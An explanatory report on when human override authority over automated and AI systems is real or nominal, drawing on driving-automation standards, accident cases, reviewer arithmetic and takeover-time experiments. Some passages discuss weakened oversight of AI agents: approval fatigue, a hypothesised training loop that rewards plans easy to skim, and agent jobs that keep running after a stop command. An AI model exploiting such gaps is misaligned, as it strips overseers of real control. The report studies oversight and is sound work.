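# When human override authority over AI is nominal rather than real

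## What a human override is and what it is supposed to do

A human override is a person's power to stop an automated system, take over from it, or reject or reverse its output. Regulators, companies and armed forces often allow the use of an AI system only if someone holds this power. For example, a car may steer itself as long as a driver sits at the wheel, and software may recommend who gets a loan as long as a bank employee makes the final decision.

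People are given the power to override an AI system in the hope that they will step in when it goes wrong and prevent harm. But the harm may happen anyway, and giving someone this power may change little except who is named in the accident report as having been in charge. An organisation chart looks the same in both cases.

*Override authority* is the recognised power to override an AI system. A *nominal override* exists on paper or on the control panel but rarely changes the outcome when the system is wrong. A *meaningful override* is one that the person can and does use in time, on good grounds, and with effect. Because the difference depends on what happens when the system is wrong, a low count of interventions is weak evidence that an override is nominal. An operator who has not touched the stop button for a year may have been watching a system that made no mistakes. Baum and Laux (2026),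 in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a paper on the causal role of people in AI systems, make a similar point about a watcher who deliberately leaves a good output alone. The watcher changes nothing, but would have corrected a defective output.

### Stopping, taking over, approving

The simplest human override is a stop button. If a robot lawnmower heads for the flower bed, the owner presses the button and the blades stop. The owner does not need to know how to mow a lawn or why the machine went off course. Stopping works because it puts the mower in a *safe state*, in which it does no further harm. Many systems cannot easily reach a safe state. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway can be hit by the traffic behind it.

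In a takeover, the person has to start doing the machine's job at once. Suppose a car that keeps itself in lane follows the old road markings through a construction site, towards a barrier. The driver sees this and turns the wheel. Switching the automation off is easy, but the driver also has to know the car's speed and what is in the next lane, and still be able to drive well. All of this must happen within the *time budget*, the time between the first sign that intervention is needed and the moment when it is too late.

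Approval is slower. For example, a bank's software recommends refusing a loan, and an employee reads the file and accepts or rejects the recommendation. The employee needs to form an independent view of the application, which takes minutes that the bank has to pay for. An official who can reverse a decision after it has been issued has a similar power.

### In the loop and on the loop

With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The easiest way to tell the two apart is by what happens if the person does nothing. A loan application that needs a person's approval waits in a queue, while a self-driving car that a person is only supervising keeps driving.

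Baum and Laux find this boundary between levels 5 and 6 of an older ten-step scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time, so a person who doesn't respond now allows the action instead of blocking it.

Baum and Laux accept that their definition counts a compulsory signature as a gate even if the signer never reads the page. They conclude that someone who must approve every decision, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but is not overseeing anything. A well-prepared watcher on the loop may protect people better. A person's influence also depends on timing. Someone who watches in real time can change the current decision, someone who reads the logs once a week can change only later decisions, and someone who sets limits in advance shapes what the system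 may do at all. One person can hold several of these positions. The driver of an automated car chooses the destination (a gate) and can take back the steering (a switch), but cannot control emergency braking in real time because it happens too fast for anyone to correct.

Outside such papers, writers use "human in the loop" loosely. *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), applies the phrase to anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision. *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, a practitioner's note on weapons and AI by Saxton (2026), counts four arrangements with that name, including one in which people correct a model before it is switched on and another in which they have no chance to intervene in time. A promise of "a human in the loop" is not very informative unless readers know what the system does without that human.

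### The two driving levels that depend on an override

Road vehicles have the most settled vocabulary. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Levels 2 and 3 rely on a human override in quite different ways.

Level 2 is *partial automation*. The system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, summarises this in *Levels of Automation* as "You drive, you monitor." PAVE's *SAE Levels* (2026), a public handout, explains that people using such a system are still driving even with their feet off the pedals and their hands off the wheel. The system recognises only some hazards, so the driver must often notice without any warning that it is time to step in.

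Level 3 is *conditional automation*. Under set conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway, the system does all the driving and the driver may look away. When those conditions end or something breaks, the vehicle issues a *takeover request*, a signal that the driver must resume control. In one example from the standard, a car in a traffic jam reaches a crash scene and hands control back to the driver to steer around it. SAE International expects the system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. It also expects the driver to react to some obvious faults, such as a broken suspension part, without a request.

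A Level 4 system does not need a human rescuer, because it must be able to bring the vehicle to a stable stop by itself. The standard lets designers block a human takeover at this level to reduce the risk of a crash. So engineers do not assume that adding an override always makes a system safer.

SAE International's levels assign roles according to the design of the system, so a driver who neglects the road "still has the role of driver". That is sensible for a classification, but it means a car can be correctly labelled "Level 2", with the driver responsible for watching the road, even when no one is watching.

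### What the person is there for

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons a lawmaker might want a person involved in an automated decision. Four matter most for judging an override.

The obvious purpose of a human override is to catch errors, which include not only wrong facts but also outputs that are right for most people and wrong for the person at hand. For example, software that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that blood transfusions are available, and a doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses them has to correct the estimate. A person may also correct a bias that the system has learned from its data, or take over when the system fails completely.

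A human override is also meant to protect the dignity of the person affected. Some people hold that letting software decide a prison sentence or a dismissal treats a human being as an object. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong form of this argument from a weak one. In the strong form, the presence of a human decision-maker in itself makes the decision more humane. In the weak form, the human matters only by doing something useful, such as considering the individual's circumstances or hearing an objection. An attentive official who cannot change the result therefore still shows respect on the strong view but contributes almost nothing on the weak one.

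The third reason is to give the affected person an official to appeal to, who can hear their side, give reasons and reopen the case. The appeal can come after the decision if the official is reachable and has the power to change it.

Finally, an override can make it clear who is responsible. Crootof and colleagues think it may be legitimate to hold a person responsible if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Without those things, the person risks becoming a *moral crumple zone*, Madeleine Elish's term for someone who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control.

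An override can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Suppose an office uses software to decide welfare claims. A back-room team that repairs faulty decisions catches errors but gives claimants no one to speak to. A clerk who listens patiently and explains a refusal, but cannot change it, may help preserve the claimant's dignity but corrects no errors. A manager who signs the week's decisions in one batch provides someone to hold responsible and probably little else. Some other purposes, such as slowing the system down or preserving a job, can be met without good judgement. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people in the loop are there mainly as proof that something has been done. They also point out that nobody can assess whether the person improves matters without first knowing what the person was meant to do.

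### Five steps from problem to effect

To prevent harm, an override has to work as a sequence. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by researchers from computer science, psychology and law, define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when needed. Intervention, on their account, takes both the understanding to recognise that action is necessary and the control to carry it out. Those two conditions break down into five steps, and each can fail separately:

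1. Notice the problem. Before the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another vessel in 2017, two helmsmen failed to realise that the wrong station was steering the ship, because the display showed this in tiny type.
2. Judge it correctly. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had training materials with too little information about its automated flight-control system, and so had little to go on when it misfired.
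3. Be free to act. A claims handler thinks the software is wrong but lets the refusal stand, because her employer counts every departure from the software against her.
4. Act in time. A missile skimming the sea leaves a ship's crew two or three seconds, too little for anyone to approve each shot of an automatic defence gun.
5. Have the act take effect. A user presses "stop" in a chat window, and a job that the AI had already started on another computer keeps running.

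Because every step depends on the ones before it, the chance that the whole override works is a product:

P(override works) = P(notice) × P(judge correctly) × P(free to act) × P(in time) × P(takes effect)

Each factor is the probability that its step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did. If a person managed each of the five steps nine times out of ten, the override would work about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If any factor is close to zero, improving the others achieves almost nothing. For example, a better alarm does not help a claims handler who is afraid to disagree with the software.

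The formula covers only cases in which the system is wrong. When the system is right, poor judgement can lead to a *false override*, which replaces a correct output with a wrong one. A loan officer who rejected every recommendation would catch all the software's errors but would be useless, because they would also reject every correct recommendation. Gaube and colleagues' most demanding standard of effectiveness therefore requires a person to correct wrong outputs and leave correct ones alone, well enough that the human and machine together do better than either would alone.

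### Complacency and bias

Psychologists who study automation have named two common ways in which the early steps fail. *Automation complacency* is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. For example, a driver whose car has kept its lane for months starts glancing at the phone. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking the evidence oneself. A loan officer sees "refuse" on the screen and does not look at the applicant's payslips.

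Complacency is a lapse in watching and mostly damages the first step, as when the driver never sees the barrier. Bias affects the decision, as when the loan officer looks straight at the case but accepts the recommendation instead of making a judgement. Bias can lead someone to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission). Errors of omission can look much like complacency from outside. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), treat complacency and bias as overlapping, with attention at the centre of both. The distinction is still useful because a louder alarm may bring a driver's eyes back to the road but do nothing for an officer who already trusts the screen too much.

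### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Governments are promising human control in general terms. On 30 November, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

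Meanwhile, AI systems have become harder to supervise. AI agents, programs that carry out long, multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, can delete files or move money along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents generate actions and intermediate results faster than people can meaningfully review them. Users also have to get the task done while supervising the agent. Many agents pause to ask for permission, which formally keeps the user in the loop. But as the requests keep coming, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Users still have the same override authority over each request, even when they no longer review it closely.

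## Why people who supervise automation can fail, and why they are blamed

Operators of chemical plants and power stations were supervising automatic systems decades before anyone had to approve an AI agent's actions. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this job is harder than it looks. Engineers often automate a process because they think people are unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The system therefore takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to handle the failures and odd situations that nobody planned for.

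### Bainbridge's ironies

Those situations call for skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can raise a tank's temperature smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments. A novice overshoots, then corrects too far. Bainbridge argues that after years of watching a computer do the job, the expert may have become a novice. Something is probably already wrong with the plant when the operator has to take over, so they can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

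Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who takes over suddenly has no time for that and must act on very little information. Bainbridge also mentions a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators would not have.

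Bainbridge concludes from laboratory studies of vigilance that nobody, however motivated, can maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can require operators to record readings at intervals, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

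If a computer works faster than a person and takes more into account, the person also cannot check each decision as it is made. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But the company may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. It is then unclear why the operator's judgement should decide which results are acceptable, and Bainbridge calls the operator's job "an impossible task".

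Bainbridge still thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers, so the remedies depend on how fast things go wrong. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut down automatically. If the plant can safely run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If a failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge says they should not build the plant. To keep their skills, operators could run the process by hand for a short time in each shift or practise on a simulator, although a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Operators of the systems that fail least often may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job.

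*Ironies of Automation* argues from earlier studies and does not measure how often supervisors fail. Barry Strauch, a former US accident investigator, cites some direct support in his tribute to the paper, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017). In an experiment by Wickens and Kessel, people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automated one. There is also a danger of seeing people only as the weak part. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variability in human performance is an indispensable asset and that few of the usual safety measures would work without it. When operators prevent accidents by quietly working around bad procedures, there is no accident to study.

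Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and suggest that the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often train models on users' reactions. If tired users approve any plan that reads smoothly, training may reward smooth plans that are easy to skim, and users will review the next plan even less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues have not shown this happening in a real product. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they unfold.

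### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by taking the force of a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that blaming the operator of an automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation, even if nobody intends it to.

One of Elish's two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off emergency pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

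In this report's terms, this was a false override. The operators knew that something was wrong, were free to act, and acted with immediate effect, but they misjudged the situation. Newspapers blamed human error within weeks. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that without the human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse. But managers had put up with weeks of trouble from the clogged pipe, and designers had built a control room that misled the operators.

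The other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly with fewer automatic protections than usual. One pilot pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings lost lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down. But the aircraft's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, making the correct action seem wrong. Neither pilot could feel through his own control stick what the other was doing. The aircraft crashed four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

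French investigators listed causes that included the crew's responses, their training and the feedback the aircraft gave them. American headlines focused on the pilots. Some articles mentioned further down that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish adds that the rules for certifying autopilots make it likely that pilots will be blamed. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

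Elish also gives a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The display showed that the dose had not been delivered when it had, so technicians gave it again. The accidents became public only about two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when reporters need an explanation before investigators have one. It also seems to matter whether the operators could see that anything was wrong. The Therac-25 technicians could not, while the crews at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 faced many alarms.

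Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often operators take the blame unfairly. The evidence is mostly press coverage and official reports, with an emphasis on American attitudes. Elish expressly sets legal liability aside, so headlines blaming the pilots don't establish who compensated the families. In both main cases the operators made serious mistakes, so some of the blame may have been fair. The cases do show that someone can have full authority on paper while other people control much of what decides the outcome. Elish raises the same concern about the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash of 2018.

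### Multiplying the five steps

Few supervisors look hopeless at any single step. Suppose that a person notices 80% of a system's failures and judges 80% of those correctly. They are free to act in 90% of the cases they have judged correctly, act in time in 70% of the remaining ones, and find that the controls respond in 90% of those. The chance that the whole override works is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.36

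The person prevents harm in about 36% of failures. For the override to work 90% of the time, each of five equally reliable steps would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

The formula also shows which improvements would help most. Raising the chance of acting in time from 0.7 to 0.9 would increase the total to 47%, while making the controls perfectly reliable would increase it only to 40%. Bainbridge's argument is discouraging because one cause, a lack of practice, reduces several factors at once. If years of smooth operation reduce the chances of noticing and of judging correctly from 0.8 to 0.6 each, the total drops to about 20%.

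Multiplying averages from separate tests can mislead. If half of all failures are slow and half are fast, a driver could notice 90% of the slow ones and 30% of the fast ones, an average of 60%. Given a warning, the same driver might react in time to 90% of slow failures and 10% of fast ones, an average of 50%. Multiplying the averages gives 30%, but the driver would deal with 42% of the failures, because the ones they notice are mostly slow. The estimate can also be too high. A driver who notices hazards late has less time to act, so a test with early warnings overstates how well the override works.

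### When errors are rare

The five-step chain leaves out false overrides. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1% of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors but overturns 5% of the correct outputs.

| | Without the reviewer | With the reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong outputs left standing | 100 | 40 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overturned | 0 | 495 |
| Total errors | 100 | 535 |

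The reviewer fixes 60 errors but creates 495, because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1. To break even, the reviewer could wrongly overturn only about 0.6% of the correct outputs (60 out of 9,900).

More generally, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. The reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

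*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The same reviewer would be useful alongside a worse system. If 10% of the outputs were wrong, they would fix 600 errors and create 450. With this catch rate and false override rate, the reviewer helps only if the system is wrong more than about 7.7% of the time. As the system improves, a reviewer who used to reduce the total number of errors can start to increase it without doing anything differently.

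*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in a test of AI planning software, where the checker was a program rather than a person. The program could replace the plan that had won a majority vote among candidate plans. It corrected 90 wrong choices but replaced 175 right ones with wrong ones. Limiting the program to close votes prevented most of this damage but left no net benefit, since it then corrected 38 wrong choices and replaced 39 right ones with wrong ones.

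Counting errors makes sense only if they all do the same harm. In the example with 10,000 decisions, the reviewer is worth having if a missed error does more than 8.25 times as much harm as a false override (495 divided by 60). Airport security may well meet that condition, because people may die if a scanner clears a bag with a weapon in it, while a guard who opens a harmless bag delays a passenger by a few minutes. If a missed error is 100 times as bad as a false override, the reviewer in the example cuts the total harm from 10,000 units to 4,495. At Three Mile Island the false override was the worse error, since switching the pumps off did far more harm than leaving them on would have.

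The arithmetic so far assumes that the reviewer stays equally good as errors become rarer. But *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on checking AI output where mistakes are very serious, notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. Checking a very accurate system may therefore take more effort, not less. A higher volume of work can also outweigh better review. In the paper's example, AI triples the number of applications that reach a review agency while better screening halves the error rate, so the agency approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

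### The with-and-without test

These calculations suggest a way to judge an override. Compare the system with the person and without them, and ask two questions:

1. How much does the expected harm change?
2. How much does the share of liability that falls on the person change?

Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all outcomes, including those the supervisor causes. Liability here covers damages, prosecution and discipline at work. An override mainly moves blame when it has little effect on expected harm but a large effect on liability.

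Suppose a company runs delivery robots on city pavements and expects them to cause £500,000 of harm a year, for which it would be fully liable. It hires a remote supervisor to watch forty robots at once and press a stop button if one is about to hit somebody. The supervisor is rarely looking at the right robot, so the expected harm falls by only 3%, to £485,000. But the company's rules make the supervisor responsible for any collision they "could have stopped", which shifts 60% of the liability from the company to the supervisor.

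A second company starts from the same expected harm and has the same rules, but gives each supervisor two slow robots. The expected harm falls to £200,000. Its supervisors carry just as large a share of the liability, but they also prevent most of the harm, so they are not mainly there to take the blame.

Measuring what a supervisor contributes means comparing outcomes with and without that person while keeping everything else the same. If a company adds a supervisor and lowers its robots' top speed in the same week, the drop in accidents does not show what the supervisor achieved. The result also depends on what the supervised system is compared with. A partially automated car with nobody watching the road would soon crash, so almost any driver looks useful by comparison. Deciding whether people should use the car at all requires comparing the car and its driver with the realistic alternative,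 such as the same driver in an ordinary car.

The test does not cover an override's other purposes, such as giving someone a fair hearing. But a company that defends an override as a safety measure is making a claim about harm, and the test applies to that claim.

### Can blame make people careful?

Moving responsibility onto a person might prevent harm. A driver who could go to prison for a crash has a strong reason to watch the road, and if the driver does watch, the expected harm falls. On this view, the second change in the test partly causes the first.

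There is some evidence that people use automated advice more carefully when they have a stake in being right. In the experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice made people almost stop suspending judgement, although the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, participants sought the advice less and answered more accurately, but they still suspended judgement far less often than people who had no AI to consult. However, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

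Rare errors weaken the incentive as well. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model a worker who checks an AI's output and chooses an effort *x* between 0 and 1. The AI is wrong with probability *p*, and the worker catches a wrong output with a probability that rises with effort. In a simple version of the model, that probability equals *x* and the effort costs the worker *x*²/2. If the employer pays *R* for each correct output, the worker chooses *x* to maximise

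*R* × (1 − *p*(1 − *x*)) − *x*²/2

and the best choice is *x* = *pR*. The *p* is there because effort makes a difference only when the AI is wrong. To get an effort of 0.6, the employer has to pay 6 per correct output if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 60 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and 600 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that cleverer payment rules do not solve the problem. As long as pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping the worker attentive grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

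Penalizing workers for each missed error has the same problem, because they risk the penalty only when the AI is wrong. A penalty that keeps them alert when the AI is often wrong may therefore have little effect when it is rarely wrong. The model assumes that people calculate what benefits them, but a conscientious nurse may check carefully however unlikely an error is.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If the employer falsifies the AI's output in 5% of tasks and pays a bonus of 12 for each planted error that the worker corrects, the worker's effort is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, however accurate the AI is. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. The model can't be used to resolve this disagreement, because its workers never overturn a correct output, which real reviewers sometimes do. If reviewers get into trouble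 only for the errors they miss, their safest course is to reject anything doubtful, so they override more correct outputs.

Even a very careful person can improve only some of the five steps. Suppose that, in the earlier chain, fear of blame raises the probabilities of noticing and judging from 0.8 to 0.95 each. The override then works about 51% of the time instead of 36%. But if the system leaves so little time that the person can act soon enough in only 5% of cases, the same extra care raises the total only from 2.6% to 3.7%, so the threat of blame makes the person more anxious but barely improves safety.

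Making someone responsible for an outcome prevents harm only if that person can affect it. Fairness is another reason to assign responsibility only to people who can. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, notes that moral responsibility usually requires both a causal link to the outcome and enough understanding of the situation. Participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had done less to cause the drone's crash than participants who had a choice.

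Blaming the wrong person can also make a system more dangerous. A driver can put away their phone, but the manufacturer decides how early the car gives a warning. If drivers take the blame for warnings that come too late, the manufacturer has less reason to issue them sooner.

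## Experiments on how fast drivers take back control

To measure how early a car has to warn its driver, researchers put people in a car that drives itself, give them a reason to take over, and time their response. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. Drivers took 2.72 seconds to respond on average, but an average gives little information about the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash.

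### How a takeover study works

Participants usually sit in a driving simulator, which can be anything from a desk with a few monitors to a complete car on a moving platform. They switch on the automation and take their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. Many get a side task, such as reading, texting or watching a film, so that they stop looking at the road. The car then approaches something it cannot handle, such as two crashed vehicles blocking its lane, and issues a takeover request. Researchers time how long the driver takes after the request to first brake, steer or press a button. Many count a movement only once the steering wheel has turned by two degrees or the brake pedal has moved a tenth of its travel. In studies without a takeover request, they start timing when the hazard appears.

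Takeover time measures only part of an override. The takeover request spares the driver most of the work of noticing the problem, and timing ends before it is clear whether the manoeuvre worked. A driver who jerks the wheel the wrong way after 1.5 seconds records a shorter time than one who checks the mirror and changes lane smoothly after three.

### What makes drivers faster or slower

The 129 studies contain 520 mean or median takeover times, one for each group or condition, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers near the fast end only had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared, while those at the slow end had a 60-second countdown. Any single takeover time given for "the human driver" therefore needs a description of the situation.

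Drivers took over much faster in high-urgency situations, averaging 2.25 seconds compared with 3.95 seconds in low-urgency ones. In most of the high-urgency situations, the car would hit something within eight seconds, but Zhang and colleagues also included tests in which researchers told people to react as fast as they could. In the low-urgency situations, no collision was in sight or drivers had at least 15 seconds to spare.

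Those averages come from experiments that also differed in other ways. Comparisons within a single experiment are better evidence of causes, because the researchers changed one thing and kept the rest the same. In such comparisons, holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds on average, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Much of the delay may therefore come from having to put the device down and find the wheel. Drivers also responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a light alone, although few studies tested this. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

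A handheld device may delay takeover by less than 1.33 seconds. When Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for other differences between the studies, a handheld device raised the takeover time in a typical urgent situation by only 0.56 seconds, from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds.

Practice also matters, as people responded about one second faster the second time they had to take over. *Were they in the loop during automated driving?* (Louw, Madigan and colleagues, 2017) reports a simulator experiment in which 75 people supervised a partially automated car, and the vehicle in front braked hard twice during the drive. Nineteen people crashed into it the first time, but only four did the second time, at most about 15 minutes later.

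In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove under more than one condition, so many of the published times probably come from drivers who had practised a few minutes earlier. A driver on a real road may face the first emergency after months without one, so the first attempt in an experiment, which is slower than later attempts, is a better guide to that situation.

### Why people take longer when they have longer

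Drivers with a large time budget took 1.35 seconds longer to respond than drivers with a small one. Zhang and colleagues summarise an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton that shows the same pattern. Mean takeover times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds respectively.

This is probably because people do not hurry when they don't need to. With ten seconds available, a driver can look in the mirrors, sit up and work out what is going on before touching the controls. Takeover time therefore reflects motivation as well as ability, and someone who takes four seconds might have managed it in two. This may also explain why older drivers were not clearly slower, since a cautious person may take over promptly even when it isn't necessary.

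A short takeover time is therefore not a sign of safety. Several of the studies found that drivers with little time responded fast but braked or steered violently. Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis later reviewed 51 studies and, according to NRSO, a road-safety observatory in Athens, found that shorter takeover times went together with harder braking and swerving and with less steady lane-keeping. This does not prove that haste causes bad driving, because a sudden emergency calls for a response that is both fast and hard.

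Sekadakis's doctoral dissertation, *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, describes a simulator experiment in which drivers used either an ordinary display or a new one that combined images, sounds and vibration. With the new display, drivers recognised the takeover request sooner but took longer to complete the takeover. They were also less distracted and came dangerously close to other vehicles less often, so comparing the displays by takeover time alone would have favoured the worse one.

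Extra warning time still helps, because drivers respond only slightly more slowly when they have it. In Sekadakis's analysis of the earlier studies, takeovers took about 0.11 seconds longer for each additional second of time budget. At that rate, five more seconds of warning would slow the response by about half a second, leaving the driver with a net gain of about four and a half seconds.

### The slow tail

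A car that gives drivers only the average takeover time will leave many of them too little time. Takeover times are typically skewed, with most people responding within a few seconds and a few taking much longer. The slow minority cause the collisions. Zhang and colleagues had only averages, so they warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or set a safe time budget. They found a strong correlation (0.82) between the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the times spread. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore tend to produce more very slow drivers.

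A calculation shows how much the tail can matter. Suppose that takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. These are realistic values: in one simulator experiment, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. Suppose also that the times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. The bell curve then has

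σ² = ln(1 + (1.5/3)²) ≈ 0.223, so σ ≈ 0.472

μ = ln 3 − σ²/2 ≈ 0.987

and the share of drivers who take longer than *t* seconds is

P(T > *t*) = 1 − Φ((ln *t* − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for drivers holding a phone, on the assumption that the phone adds 1.33 seconds to the mean and that the standard deviation stays at half the mean.

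| Time since the request | Distance covered at 120 km/h | Drivers who have not responded | The same, holding a phone |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 s | 133 m | 20% | 47% |
| 7 s | 233 m | 2% | 11% |
| 10 s | 333 m | 0.3% | 2% |

The phone adds less than a second and a half to the average response time, but makes a response of more than seven seconds about five times as likely.

Even these figures understate the danger, because a driver who has just touched the brake is still moving at full speed. Suppose the request comes when a car travelling at 120 km/h is 233 metres, or seven seconds, from a stationary lorry. Braking hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 69 metres to stop, so the driver has to start braking within 4.9 seconds. About 10% of drivers would miss that deadline, although only 2% take longer than seven seconds. Some of those who braked too late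 could still steer around the lorry if the next lane were free.

The lognormal curve may underestimate how many drivers respond very late or not at all. The formula describes people who are awake and trying to respond, but some drivers may be asleep, drunk or ill. If just 1% of drivers never respond, the share who have not responded after ten seconds rises from 0.3% to about 1.3%. Small experiments are unlikely to detect such rare cases. Many of the studies had about 20 participants, and if 0.3% of people take longer than ten seconds, a group of 20 has only about a 5% chance of including at least one of them.

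The published averages also leave out some of the slowest drivers. Zhang and colleagues point out that a participant who never reacted before the collision has no takeover time, and so is not counted in the mean. In the example above, a time budget of four seconds would exclude the slowest 20% of drivers and lower the mean from 3 seconds to 2.4. This is another reason why drivers seem to take over faster when time budgets are short.

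Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. Only three of the 129 studies took place on real roads and two on test tracks, according to slides from L3Pilot (2020), a European research project on automated driving. People in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, which may make them slower to act than on a road. Zhang and colleagues think simulators may still correctly show what makes drivers faster or slower, even if the measured times are inaccurate.

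In a more recent review, Liang, Calvert and van Lint cite 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers recorded in real cars. The drivers took only 1.14 seconds on average. But they were probably test drivers, whose job was to watch for faults, so the figure may not apply to ordinary drivers.

### Looking at the hazard and hitting it

Partial automation gives drivers a harder task, because the car may not warn them. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested how well 106 drivers managed this in three experiments with a real car on a test track.

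The crash figures come from 76 of these drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes their test in detail. For 30 minutes, the participants supervised a car that followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h and made no mistakes. A safety driver sat in the back seat. Then the vehicle in front changed lane and revealed either a garbage bag or an inflatable car in the road, about 60 metres and three seconds ahead. The automation did not brake or give a warning, so the participant had to steer or brake to avoid a collision.

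Of the 76 drivers, 21 crashed even though they were looking at the object. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%. The researchers had told all the drivers that they had to supervise the car and that it could not deal with some situations, such as objects in the lane. Whenever drivers looked away too much, the car reminded them to watch the road, and they looked back at it.

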